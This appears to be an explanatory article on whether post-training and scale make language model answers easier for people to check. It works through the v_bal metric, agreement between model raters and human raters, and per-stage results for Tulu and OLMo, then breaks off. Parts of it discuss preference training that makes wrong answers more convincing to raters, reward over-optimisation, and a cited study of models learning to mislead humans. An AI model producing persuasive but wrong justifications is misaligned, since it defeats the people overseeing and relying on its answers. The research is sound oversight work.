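# Do post-training and model scale make language model answers easier for people to check?

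## What does it mean for an answer to be verifiable?

A language model's answer is verifiable to the extent that a reader who has the answer and its explanation can tell whether the answer is right. Developers improve language models mainly through post-training and scale. Post-training is the further training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant, and scale means larger models, more training text and more computing power. Both usually raise the share of right answers, but that doesn't establish whether they also help readers pick out the wrong ones.

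A school arithmetic problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows the difference. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. One wrong solution printed in the paper gives Shawna's age as 3 × 3 = 9 and her father's as 5 × 9 = 36. Suppose the same 36 came with a smoother explanation instead: applying the two ratios to Aliya's age gives the father's age directly, and the result is what one would expect for the parent of a nine-year-old.

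To find the mistake in the first version, a reader only needs to know that 5 × 9 is 45. The second version has no faulty line, so the reader can find the mistake only by solving the problem from scratch. The explanation then doesn't help the reader check the answer and only gives false reassurance.

In both versions, the answer is 36, and the justification is the reasoning or explanation around it that the reader sees. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, exclude from the justification any hidden reasoning, which a model generates before it replies and the user never sees. A rater is a person, or a language model standing in for one (a model rater), who judges whether the answer is right. Verifiability is how well raters can tell right answers from wrong ones when they can see the justification.

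That definition covers both wrong and right answers. The catch rate, P(reject | wrong), is the share of wrong answers that raters reject. A wrong answer that raters accept is a false acceptance. A rater who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but be useless, so the share of right answers that raters accept, P(accept | right), also matters. Zhu and colleagues combine the two rates in a score called balanced verifiability, or v_bal, which also takes into account how a rater who had not seen the justification judged each answer.

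An answer can show its working and still be hard to check. A second wrong solution from OpenAI makes Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the solution uses the father's ratio for Shawna, and a reader who checks the arithmetic without going back to the question will miss the error. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in image descriptions into obvious and elusive ones, a difference that the label "incorrect" would not record. Calling a visibly cloudy sky clear is an obvious error, while calling a boat wooden is an elusive one if the picture hardly shows the material. Five people judged each item, with a limit of 20 seconds. An error counts as obvious if at least four of them judged it correctly, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did and the median response took more than 12 seconds.

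The definition includes a time limit because verifiability depends on who is reading and for how long. Given an afternoon, most adults could check the answer about Shawna's father without any justification. Researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader with limited skill or time can follow and check reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested legibility by giving people 45 seconds to check each solution.

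### Accuracy, faithfulness, calibration and citations

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right, regardless of how raters judge them. Zhu and colleagues point out that it is easily confused with verifiability. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it will also be right 90% of the time, but will miss all 100 errors in 1,000 answers. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the rater's does too, even though the rater still catches no errors. A study that reports only how often raters were right overall can therefore show an improvement when raters have become no better at finding mistakes.

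A justification is faithful if it reports how the model actually reached its answer. A model might have seen a near-copy of the Shawna problem in training, recalled 45, and then produced two multiplications to justify it. That justification would misreport the computation, but a reader could still use it to check the answer. Conversely, a complete and true account of the arithmetic inside the network could be too long for anyone to use to check anything. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish explaining a model's reasoning from making its output legible, and note that either can occur without the other. They compare legible output to the written opinions we ask of courts. A lawyer can test such an opinion against the statute without knowing the order in which the judge thought of its arguments. A related quality, simulatability, is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model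 will do on other inputs, which is also separate from whether this answer is right.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its chance of being right, so 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain are correct. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't use its confidence to decide which answers to reject. Confidence that varies from answer to answer is more useful because it can help readers choose which answers to check more carefully, but it still doesn't show them which step went wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat calibrated wording as one possible aid to raters, to be tested like any other, and distinguish it from verifiability itself.

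A statement is supported by citations when the sources attached to it back it up. Such support is often the best help a reader can get with a factual claim, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for verifiability. A reader can check the answer to the Shawna problem without any source. A factual answer can cite a page that agrees with it but is wrong, or cite sound pages for each of its claims and then draw the wrong conclusion from them. Readers also still have to check the sources themselves, and they may not open the links.

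### What each kind of training rewards

Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that each next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text becomes more probable given the text before it. The result is a base model. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling, and plant breeders' rights. Pre-training rewards likeness to existing text, whether or not that text is true or easy to check.

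Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper with a documented training recipe, explains that the model now trains on pairs of prompts and responses, and so learns to follow instructions and give well-formatted replies. SFT rewards the model for resembling the example answers. If those answers set out their steps clearly, the model will probably learn to do so too, but it will learn this as a format, so the steps can be clearly set out and still be wrong.

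Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and moves the model towards the kind of response a rater preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. Because training rewards the response the rater preferred, an error counts against a response to the extent that the rater noticed it.

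Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older and more elaborate way to use the same comparisons. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward is a prediction of human approval, which Lambert calls "at best a proxy objective". He warns that training can over-optimise it, so that the score keeps rising but no longer tracks what people wanted.

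Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the human judgement. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under that name, for tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. The model receives a reward only if its response passes the check. "Verifiable" here means that a program can check the response, whether or not a person could. On the Shawna problem, such a program would compare the final number with the stored answer, 45. It would reward any text ending in 45, however garbled, and give nothing to any text ending in 36, whether its mistake was easy or hard to find.

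The Tülu 3 models show how much each training stage improves what it rewards. Lambert and colleagues applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released the model after each stage. In the 405-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers, from 30.4% to 49.8%. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4% to 59.9%. RLVR then raised MATH accuracy to 67.3%, while the AlpacaEval 2 score changed little, reaching 51.4%. Neither benchmark measures how likely a reader is to spot the answers that are still wrong.

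A larger model goes through the same pre-training and post-training as a smaller one, so its training objective leaves out the same things. Larger models are generally more accurate, however. Under the Tülu 3 recipe, accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 87.6% with 8 billion parameters to 93.5% with 70 billion, and accuracy on MATH rose from 43.7% to 63.0%.

Directly rewarding verifiability would require knowing whether each answer is right and whether a rater who had read the justification judged the answer correctly. RLHF and DPO use a rater's preference but no independent record of the truth, RLVR uses the truth but no rater, and pre-training and SFT use neither. So none of the usual methods directly rewards answers for helping readers find errors. These methods could still make answers easier or harder to check as a side effect. For instance, raters may like clear steps, which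 may expose mistakes. Only measurement can show which side effects occur.

### Where the question comes from

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies how to train learning systems so that their answers can be checked by people, or by systems that are better understood and need less computation. Its framework comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. In this framework, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier. In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to judge the patch at that spot. When the image had no plus, the prover sent the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

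Three years later, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models solving grade-school math problems. They define a checkable system as one that is complete and sound. Completeness requires that the prover solve every problem correctly and that the verifier accept every solution. Soundness requires that the verifier reject every wrong solution from any prover of the same model family, including one trained to deceive. No real reader meets that standard, and the researchers settle for approximations. They first found that after they trained a model for correct answers alone, people short of time judged its solutions less accurately than before, making nearly twice as many errors according to OpenAI. To address this, they used a prover-verifier game, which rewards solutions for being both correct and convincing to a small model, but this made the model's answers somewhat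 less accurate. They call this loss the legibility tax, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to reduce it by having a second model translate finished solutions into checkable form.

Zhu and colleagues measure verifiability in a way that applies to any model, however its developers trained it. Their test is less demanding than soundness in one respect, because it uses wrong answers that models happen to give rather than answers designed to mislead. A model could therefore do well on the test and still mislead readers if someone trained it to. Even with this milder test, they report that post-training and greater scale greatly improve accuracy but leave verifiability flat or worse, with the losses concentrated on wrong answers. Three models judged the answers for this finding, and the researchers had compared these raters with 19 students on 40 mathematics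 problems.

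## How is verifiability measured, and can models stand in for human raters?

Suppose that raters accept 95% of right answers and reject 40% of wrong ones. If the model they are checking is right half the time, they judge 67.5% of its answers correctly. If it is right 90% of the time, they judge 89.5% correctly, although they are no better at spotting errors than before. Both figures come from one formula, in which p is the model's accuracy:

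rater accuracy = p × P(accept | right) + (1 − p) × P(reject | wrong)

As p rises, the catch rate has less effect on the score. At p = 0.9, these raters score slightly below a rater who accepts every answer without reading it.

When most answers in a sample are wrong, a rater can score well by rejecting everything. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates each checked ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, nine of which had a planted error. Students who used the best of four display formats judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, but a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The researchers also asked students to name the faulty step, which someone who rejected everything without reading could not do.

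Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers removes both distortions, but two groups with the same accuracy can still make different errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination, each with a model's answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group of 25 also saw the model's raw reasoning, and another saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The first group accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones, while the second accepted 67.7% and 46.9%. If accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, the second group did better despite having the same accuracy.

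### How v_bal works

Zhu and colleagues designed v_bal to keep right and wrong answers separate and to account for how hard each answer is to judge without help. Raters judge each answer's correctness under two conditions. In the answer-only condition, they see the question and the final answer. In the other, they also see the justification.

The researchers then sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the answer-only verdict was correct. Within each group, they work out the share of answers that raters judge correctly once they have the justification. v_bal is the plain average of the four shares. In symbols, let G be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let c₀ be 1 if the answer-only verdict was correct and 0 if not, and let c₁ be the same for the verdict with the justification. Then:

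v_bal = ¼ × (E[c₁ | G=0, c₀=0] + E[c₁ | G=0, c₀=1] + E[c₁ | G=1, c₀=0] + E[c₁ | G=1, c₀=1])

The split by c₀ is there because a correct verdict doesn't show that the justification helped, since the answer may have been easy to judge without it. A justification can help most in the two groups that raters judged incorrectly without it. In the other two, it can only confirm a correct verdict or overturn it.

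The first column of numbers below comes from Tulu 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning. The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The other columns show what two imaginary raters would score.

| Group of answers (the paper's label) | Tulu 3.1 8B after SFT, MMLU | Rater who accepts everything | Rater who repeats the answer-only verdict |
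|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and missed without the justification (FP) | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, and caught without the justification (TN) | 0.902 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, and rejected without the justification (FN) | 0.386 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, and accepted without the justification (TP) | 0.922 | 1 | 1 |
| v_bal | 0.624 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When raters also saw the justification, they caught 28.6% of the errors they had missed from the answer alone and still flagged 90.2% of the errors they had already caught. The wrong-answer half of the score is the mean of these two rates, 0.594, and the right-answer half is 0.654.

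A rater who accepts everything fails on both wrong-answer groups, succeeds on both right-answer groups and scores 0.5, however accurate the model is. That solves the problem with plain accuracy. But a low v_bal doesn't always mean that the rater guessed or made many mistakes. As the last column shows, someone who judges 95% of bare answers correctly, ignores every justification and repeats the same verdicts also scores 0.5.

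For a similar reason, the wrong-answer half differs from the share of wrong answers that raters catch: it weights its two scores equally, whatever the group sizes. With the two Tulu scores above, if raters miss 20 of 100 wrong answers from the answer alone, they catch about 78 of the 100 with the justification. If they miss 60, they catch about 53. The wrong-answer half is 0.594 in both cases. Zhu and colleagues report the four scores but not the group sizes, so a reader can't calculate the catch rate from them. Equal weights also give small groups a large influence. If a model answers 200 questions once each and gets 95% right, its ten wrong answers determine half its score.

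### The benchmarks and the raters

The researchers drew 200 random questions from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500 contains competition problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. TruthfulQA contains questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly. For the three multiple-choice sets, a program extracted the chosen letter and compared it with the key, and a response with no recognisable letter counted as wrong. For mathematics, a program compared the final answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then checked whether any that didn't match were the same answer in another form.

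The raters were three small models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each was asked whether the response gave the correct answer and could reply only "Yes" or "No". The published scores are averages across the three models.

Each model could either give its verdict immediately or first write up to 256 tokens of reasoning. The researchers used a study with people to decide which method was closer to a human reader.

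### The human study

The study used 40 MATH500 problems of moderate difficulty, each with a model's response. To qualify, the 19 university students who took part had to correctly judge one GSM8K solution and at least four of five MATH500 solutions. Each student then judged eight answers alone and eight with their justifications, alternating between the two, and never saw the same problem twice. They had up to four minutes for each judgment, could not use paper or a calculator, and earned more if they were accurate.

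The students judged 0.836 of the bare answers correctly and 0.809 of the answers with justifications. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that justifications can hurt. Nineteen students with eight judgements each make 152 judgements per condition, and the two figures correspond to 127 and 123 correct ones. So the whole difference is four judgements. Its standard error is

√(0.836 × 0.164 / 152 + 0.809 × 0.191 / 152) ≈ 0.044

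The gap of 0.027 is about 0.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 6. These figures treat the judgements as independent, but they aren't quite, because each student made 16 and several students judged each problem. Still, the standard error would have to be less than a third as large for the gap to be statistically significant. A study would need roughly 3,100 judgements per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.027.

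The screening may also have left justifications little room to help, because these students could usually judge the answer without one. In the study by Palod and colleagues, the problems were too hard for most participants, and people who saw only the answer judged 53.8% of cases correctly, barely better than chance. Such readers depend much more on the justification.

The published human results also combine right and wrong answers. Half of the 40 answers were wrong, so the overall figures aren't inflated by an accurate model. But raters may have caught fewer wrong answers while accepting more right ones, and these changes would have partly cancelled out in the overall figures.

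### How closely did the models match people?

The researchers measured agreement between model and human raters with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each accept half the answers would agree half the time by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

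| What the model rater does | Model accuracy | Human accuracy in the same condition | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the bare answer at once | 0.550 | 0.836 | 0.065 |
| Reasons, then judges the bare answer | 0.850 | 0.836 | 0.481 |
| Judges the answer with its justification at once | 0.848 | 0.809 | 0.501 |
| Reasons, then judges the answer with its justification | 0.908 | 0.809 | 0.488 |

In all their later experiments, Zhu and colleagues used the setting with the higher kappa for each condition, so model raters reason before judging a bare answer but not before judging an answer with its justification. The paper's abstract describes the agreement as high, though kappa values between 0.41 and 0.60 count as moderate on the usual verbal scale.

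Model and human raters can reach a kappa of this size without making the same mistakes. Suppose that half the answers are right, that each kind of rater is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. With the justification in view, both are correct in 0.848 × 0.809 of cases and both are mistaken in 0.152 × 0.191, so they agree 71.5% of the time and kappa is 0.43. The same calculation for bare answers gives 0.47. The reported values are only slightly higher, at 0.501 with the justification and 0.481 without it. Most of the agreement could therefore arise because both kinds of rater are usually correct. A substitute for human readers in a study of errors should also be fooled by the answers that fool people, and these kappas are only weak evidence that the models are.

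But people may not agree with each other much more than this. Zhu and colleagues planned for at least three students to judge each problem in each condition, but they don't report a kappa between students. Two students who were each right 80.9% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would have a kappa of only 0.38.

Other studies do report how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a model judge decided whether responses broke a given rule. Kappa between the model and the people was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between the people themselves. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.801, and 27 of 54 models met the paper's standard for human-level agreement. A kappa of 0.5 is lower than these, but the tasks differ. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024)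 found a correlation of only 0.63 between different people's verdicts on a programming task. Without a comparison between people on these 40 problems, we can't tell whether the model raters did as well as a second student would have.

### Testing the measure

In the row for immediate judgements of bare answers, the low accuracy and near-zero kappa largely follow from how Zhu and colleagues selected the 40 problems. They chose them according to immediate answer-only verdicts, ten from each group, so half of those verdicts were wrong by design. They attribute the gap between this row's accuracy of 0.550 and the students' 0.836 to a difference in capability. The selection also exaggerates the rise from 0.550 to 0.848 when the justification appears, which the paper presents as evidence that justifications help weaker raters substantially.

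A second difficulty is that the chosen settings change two things at once. From the first condition to the second, the model rater gains a justification and loses the chance to reason, so a difference between the conditions could come from either change. Zhu and colleagues argue instead that this setup separates the effect of the justification from that of extra reasoning, and compare it to a single rater who deliberates more in one case than in the other.

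The table shows that the choice of reasoning settings affects whether justifications seem to help model raters. In the chosen settings, showing the justification barely changes model accuracy, which goes from 0.850 to 0.848. When the models reason in both conditions, accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.908, though with 40 problems and three raters, that rise could be due to chance.

v_bal also lacks a control for verdicts that change for no good reason. Imagine a rater who judges 85% of bare answers correctly and whose mistakes are pure luck, so that they don't recur on a second look. Sort the answers by the first verdict and have the rater judge the same bare answers again. The rater will now be right about 85% of the time in every group, including the groups made up of earlier mistakes. The resulting v_bal is 0.85, and nobody has shown the rater a justification. If the mistakes recur every time,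 the score is 0.5.

Real raters lie somewhere in between. The model raters ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, but the verdicts with and without the justification came from different prompts and different amounts of reasoning. A score such as 0.75 therefore mixes the effect of the justification with ordinary variation between the two procedures. Judging the bare answer again, under the same rules as the judgement with the justification, would show how much of the score is variation, but Zhu and colleagues didn't do this.

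These problems affect the absolute level of v_bal more than comparisons between models, because every model faces the same raters and settings. The paper's main claims, that post-training and greater scale leave v_bal flat or lower it, are such comparisons. But differences in question difficulty may bias them. A more accurate model gets fewer questions wrong, and the ones it still gets wrong are probably harder. Sorting answers by the answer-only verdict separates them into only two levels of difficulty, so part of a fall in v_bal may reflect harder questions rather than more persuasive justifications.

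The human study can't settle this, because it didn't compare training stages or model sizes. It covered one mathematics benchmark, where a careful student can often check an answer by working it out. Zhu and colleagues have no human judgements for MMLU or TruthfulQA, where a reader may not know the fact in question.

### Known limits of model raters

Researchers already use language models as judges for many purposes because models are faster and cheaper than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites earlier work in which strong models agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. But preferring one reply to another is a different task from deciding whether an answer is right, and the paper notes that agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise.

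It also lists biases in model judges. They favour whichever response appears in a certain position, which can't affect v_bal because each rater sees one response at a time. They also favour text they generated themselves. None of the models that Zhu and colleagues evaluated comes from the same family as any of their three raters, which reduces that risk, but later work has linked the preference to how familiar the text is, whoever wrote it. If so, a model rater may be too lenient towards fluent, conventional explanations even when a different model wrote them. Using several raters helps to some extent, since one of the studies reviewed in the dental paper found that a panel of small judges from different families can match human judgments better than one large judge.

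A model judge can give consistent verdicts and still differ from human raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two locally run judges with nine human annotators on 300 responses. The annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain why the judges differed from them. Measured agreement also depends on which human reference is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

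The rater's own ability is the limit most relevant to verifiability. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. It measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers accepted. Models that were better at solving the problems were generally also better at judging answers to them. Case studies suggested that this was because raters tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the answer. As problems became harder, the raters' own solutions were more often wrong, and they rejected more right answers. In the hard set, 39.1% of these mistaken rejections involved an error in the rater's own solution. On hard problems in natural-language reasoning, the raters did worse than chance.

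A rater who works this way is partly ignoring the justification. A person who can't solve the problem has to look for gaps or contradictions in the justification instead, and may be misled by different things. It isn't clear how far this applies to the verdicts behind v_bal, because Zhu and colleagues had their raters judge answers that came with justifications before writing any reasoning. But a v_bal score always depends on who the raters are. A stronger model would probably catch errors that GPT-4.1-mini accepts, and a tired reader might miss some that GPT-4.1-mini catches.

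### Simpler measures with people

When researchers can afford human raters, they usually report two more direct measures, the catch rate and its complement, the false acceptance rate. These require only a sample of wrong answers and the raters' verdicts, not a second set of raters to sort the answers. Their weakness is that the sample of wrong answers can change from one model to the next.

To compare a model before and after RLHF, Wen and colleagues calculated how often raters accepted wrong answers, using only questions that both versions had got wrong. The questions were therefore the same for both versions, and only the answers and their justifications could differ. Wen and colleagues also reported raters' overall error rate. Raters had 3 minutes for a question about a long passage and 10 minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests.

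False acceptance, the share of wrong answers that people accept, is easy to confuse with what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their study, participants who saw the model's raw reasoning accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones. Half the answers were wrong, so false trust was 41.9%. At the same acceptance rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would produce false trust of only 7.4%. False trust measures how risky it is to rely on an accepted answer, but it falls when the model becomes more accurate, even if raters get no better at catching errors.

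Verifiability can be measured by how long people take to check an answer. An answer that takes two minutes to verify is harder to check than one that takes 20 seconds, even if raters get both right. But times vary a great deal between people. In Zhou and colleagues' study of display formats, students spent an average of 64.7 seconds on each plain-text solution and 57.9 seconds with the fastest interactive format. The standard deviations were about 41 seconds, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

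Confidence ratings distinguish a rater who accepts a wrong answer with some doubt from one who is sure it is correct. Wen and colleagues asked raters to mark each output as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% likely to be correct, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. They warn against reading these figures as true probabilities, because their payment scheme discouraged raters from choosing 50%.

Ratings of helpfulness are a poorer guide to verifiability. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Explanations that argued only in favour of the answer were rated helpful most often, in 83.0% of responses. But participants who saw them also accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, the highest rate of any group.

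## Does each stage of post-training make answers easier to check?

Developers usually release only a finished model, so outsiders can rarely see what each stage of training did. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, also releases checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Zhu and colleagues used such checkpoints to follow v_bal through the post-training of two models. Tulu 3.1 8B starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and OLMo 2 7B starts from Ai2's own base model. They tested each model before post-training, after SFT, after DPO and in its final form on four benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH500, MMLU and MMLU-Pro), which gives eight model-benchmark pairs.

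The final checkpoint, which Zhu and colleagues call "Instruct", came from RLVR for both Tulu 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. In RLVR, a program checks the model's answers. *Welcome to Open Instruct*, Ai2's guide to its training code, lists RLVR as the last stage for both models, and Lambert and colleagues also put it last for the original Tülu 3. Ai2 trained Tulu 3.1 with GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, and lists it with the same SFT and DPO checkpoints as the older Tülu 3 8B. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 family, describes RLVR with an older method, PPO, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

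### From the base model to the final one

The table gives the results for the two mathematics benchmarks. The figures for the two halves, and the averages and differences that follow, were calculated from the published group scores.

| Model and benchmark | Stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong-answer half | Right-answer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Base | 0.324 | 0.737 | 0.800 | 0.675 |
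| | SFT | 0.659 | 0.854 | 0.795 | 0.914 |
| | DPO | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.713 | 0.933 |
| | Final (RLVR) | 0.882 | 0.839 | 0.743 | 0.936 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B, MATH500 | Base | 0.157 | 0.691 | 0.831 | 0.552 |
| | SFT | 0.306 | 0.755 | 0.763 | 0.748 |
| | DPO | 0.451 | 0.779 | 0.725 | 0.834 |
| | Final (RLVR) | 0.488 | 0.782 | 0.739 | 0.826 |
| OLMo 2 7B, GSM8K | Base | 0.308 | 0.672 | 0.676 | 0.668 |
| | SFT | 0.614 | 0.799 | 0.735 | 0.863 |
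| | DPO | 0.749 | 0.782 | 0.691 | 0.874 |
| | Final (RLVR) | 0.754 | 0.781 | 0.681 | 0.881 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MATH500 | Base | 0.143 | 0.653 | 0.792 | 0.514 |
| | SFT | 0.222 | 0.719 | 0.819 | 0.620 |
| | DPO | 0.317 | 0.773 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| | Final (RLVR) | 0.329 | 0.765 | 0.809 | 0.722 |

In Zhu and colleagues' results, v_bal rises from the base model to the final one in all eight pairs, by between 0.05 and 0.13. This doesn't fit their statement that v_bal "changes little throughout post-training", or their conclusion that post-training leaves verifiability flat or worse. Their summary is closer to the truth if the comparison starts from SFT, because v_bal then rises by an average of only 0.02 by the final model, and on GSM8K it falls slightly for both models.

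Post-training made these raters much better at recognising right answers but, on average, no better at catching wrong ones. Nearly all of the gain since the base model is in the right-answer half, which rises in every pair, by 0.21 on average. The wrong-answer half rises in five pairs and falls in three, for an average change of -0.014. The largest losses are Tulu's on the two mathematics benchmarks.

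This is still an improvement in verifiability, because the raters accepted many more right answers while missing only slightly more errors. If they had simply become more willing to accept every answer, their accuracy would have risen on right answers and fallen by a similar amount on wrong ones. Someone who uses a model's answers mostly to confirm what is right would notice the improvement, but someone looking for mistakes would not.

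The flat average combines two opposite changes between the base and final models. Among wrong answers that raters had missed without the justification, the share they caught after reading it rose by 0.02 on average. Among wrong answers they had already caught without the justification, the share they still rejected after reading it fell in all eight pairs, by 0.05 on average.

Comparisons with the base models are hard to interpret, however, because responses with no recognisable answer count as wrong. Some of the base models' "wrong answers" are probably text that never answers the question, which any rater can reject. SFT removes many such failures. The base models' errors would therefore look easier to catch than their real mistakes are, which would hide some improvement in how easily raters catch real mistakes after SFT.

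The low scores for the base models' right answers may have a similar cause. A rater may well reject a correct solution that runs on into unrelated text. If so, the early gain would come mostly from tidier replies, which do help readers. But few people use a base model as an assistant, so the comparison between SFT and the later stages is more relevant to the models people use.

### What SFT, DPO and RLVR each change

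Averaged over the eight pairs, the stages differ a good deal in their effects on the two halves.

| Step | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong-answer half | Right-answer half | Pairs in which the wrong-answer half fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | +0.174 | +0.079 | +0.009 | +0.148 | 3 of 8 |
| SFT to DPO | +0.089 | +0.013 | −0.039 | +0.065 | 8 of 8 |
| DPO to final (RLVR) | +0.013 | +0.006 | +0.015 | −0.004 | 1 of 8 |

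SFT accounts for four-fifths of the total rise in v_bal. It roughly doubles GSM8K accuracy for both models but does not move the wrong-answer half in a consistent direction.

DPO lowers the wrong-answer half of v_bal in every pair, by between 0.017 and 0.082. The largest drop is for Tulu on GSM8K, from 0.795 to 0.713. v_bal itself falls only on GSM8K, because on the other three benchmarks the right-answer half rises by more than the wrong-answer half falls. On GSM8K the right-answer half had less room to rise, since it was already 0.914 for Tulu and 0.863 for OLMo after SFT. Zhu and colleagues point out the fall in v_bal on GSM8K and attribute it to the wrong answers. The wrong-answer half also falls on the other three benchmarks, so their concern about DPO has wider support than v_bal alone suggests.

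After DPO, raters seem more willing to accept answers in general. They accept more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones, and their ability to tell the two apart, as measured by v_bal, hardly changes. For Tulu on MMLU, for example, raters who had rejected a wrong answer without its justification accepted it after seeing the justification about 10% of the time after SFT and 16% of the time after DPO. For right answers they had rejected, the rate rose from 39% to 53%. One would expect both increases if the justifications had become more persuasive regardless of whether the answers were right.

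RLVR then recovers part of the loss. The wrong-answer half rises in every pair except OLMo on GSM8K, by at most 0.031. In all eight pairs it is still lower for the final model than for the SFT checkpoint, though for OLMo on MMLU the difference is only 0.002. It's hard to say why RLVR helps. Two of the three largest gains are on MMLU-Pro, where the last stage changed accuracy by only about one percentage point in either direction, so those two gains don't seem to come from the model learning to solve more problems.

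### How firm are these differences?

All of these effects are small, and Zhu and colleagues publish no error bars. An accuracy such as 0.882 isn't possible with one answer to each of a benchmark's 200 questions, so the scores probably rest on several answers per question, but a rough calculation can bracket the uncertainty. The standard error of the wrong-answer half is

½ × √(a(1 − a)/n₁ + b(1 − b)/n₂)

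where a and b are the two group scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers in the groups. With one answer per question, Tulu would give about 68 wrong answers on GSM8K after SFT and 36 after DPO. If both sets split evenly between the two groups, the standard errors are 0.048 and 0.073, and that of the difference is 0.087. The observed fall of 0.082 would be slightly less than one standard error. With five answers per question, all independent, the standard error would shrink to 0.039 and the fall would be about twice as large. Repeated answers to one question often share a mistake, so the truth probably lies between these cases. In either case the largest single fall in the study is weak evidence when taken alone.

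The consistency of the falls is better evidence. If DPO had no effect and each pair were as likely to rise as to fall, all eight would fall only once in 256 times. But the pairs aren't independent. Both models come from the same laboratory and were trained with similar recipes, they answered questions from the same four benchmarks, and the same three raters judged their answers. A habit shared by those raters, such as leniency towards a style common in Ai2's preference data, could produce all eight falls. The result is therefore stronger evidence about DPO as Ai2 applied it to two small models than about preference optimisation in general.

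A more troubling problem is that the final Tulu model has three different GSM8K scores in the same paper.

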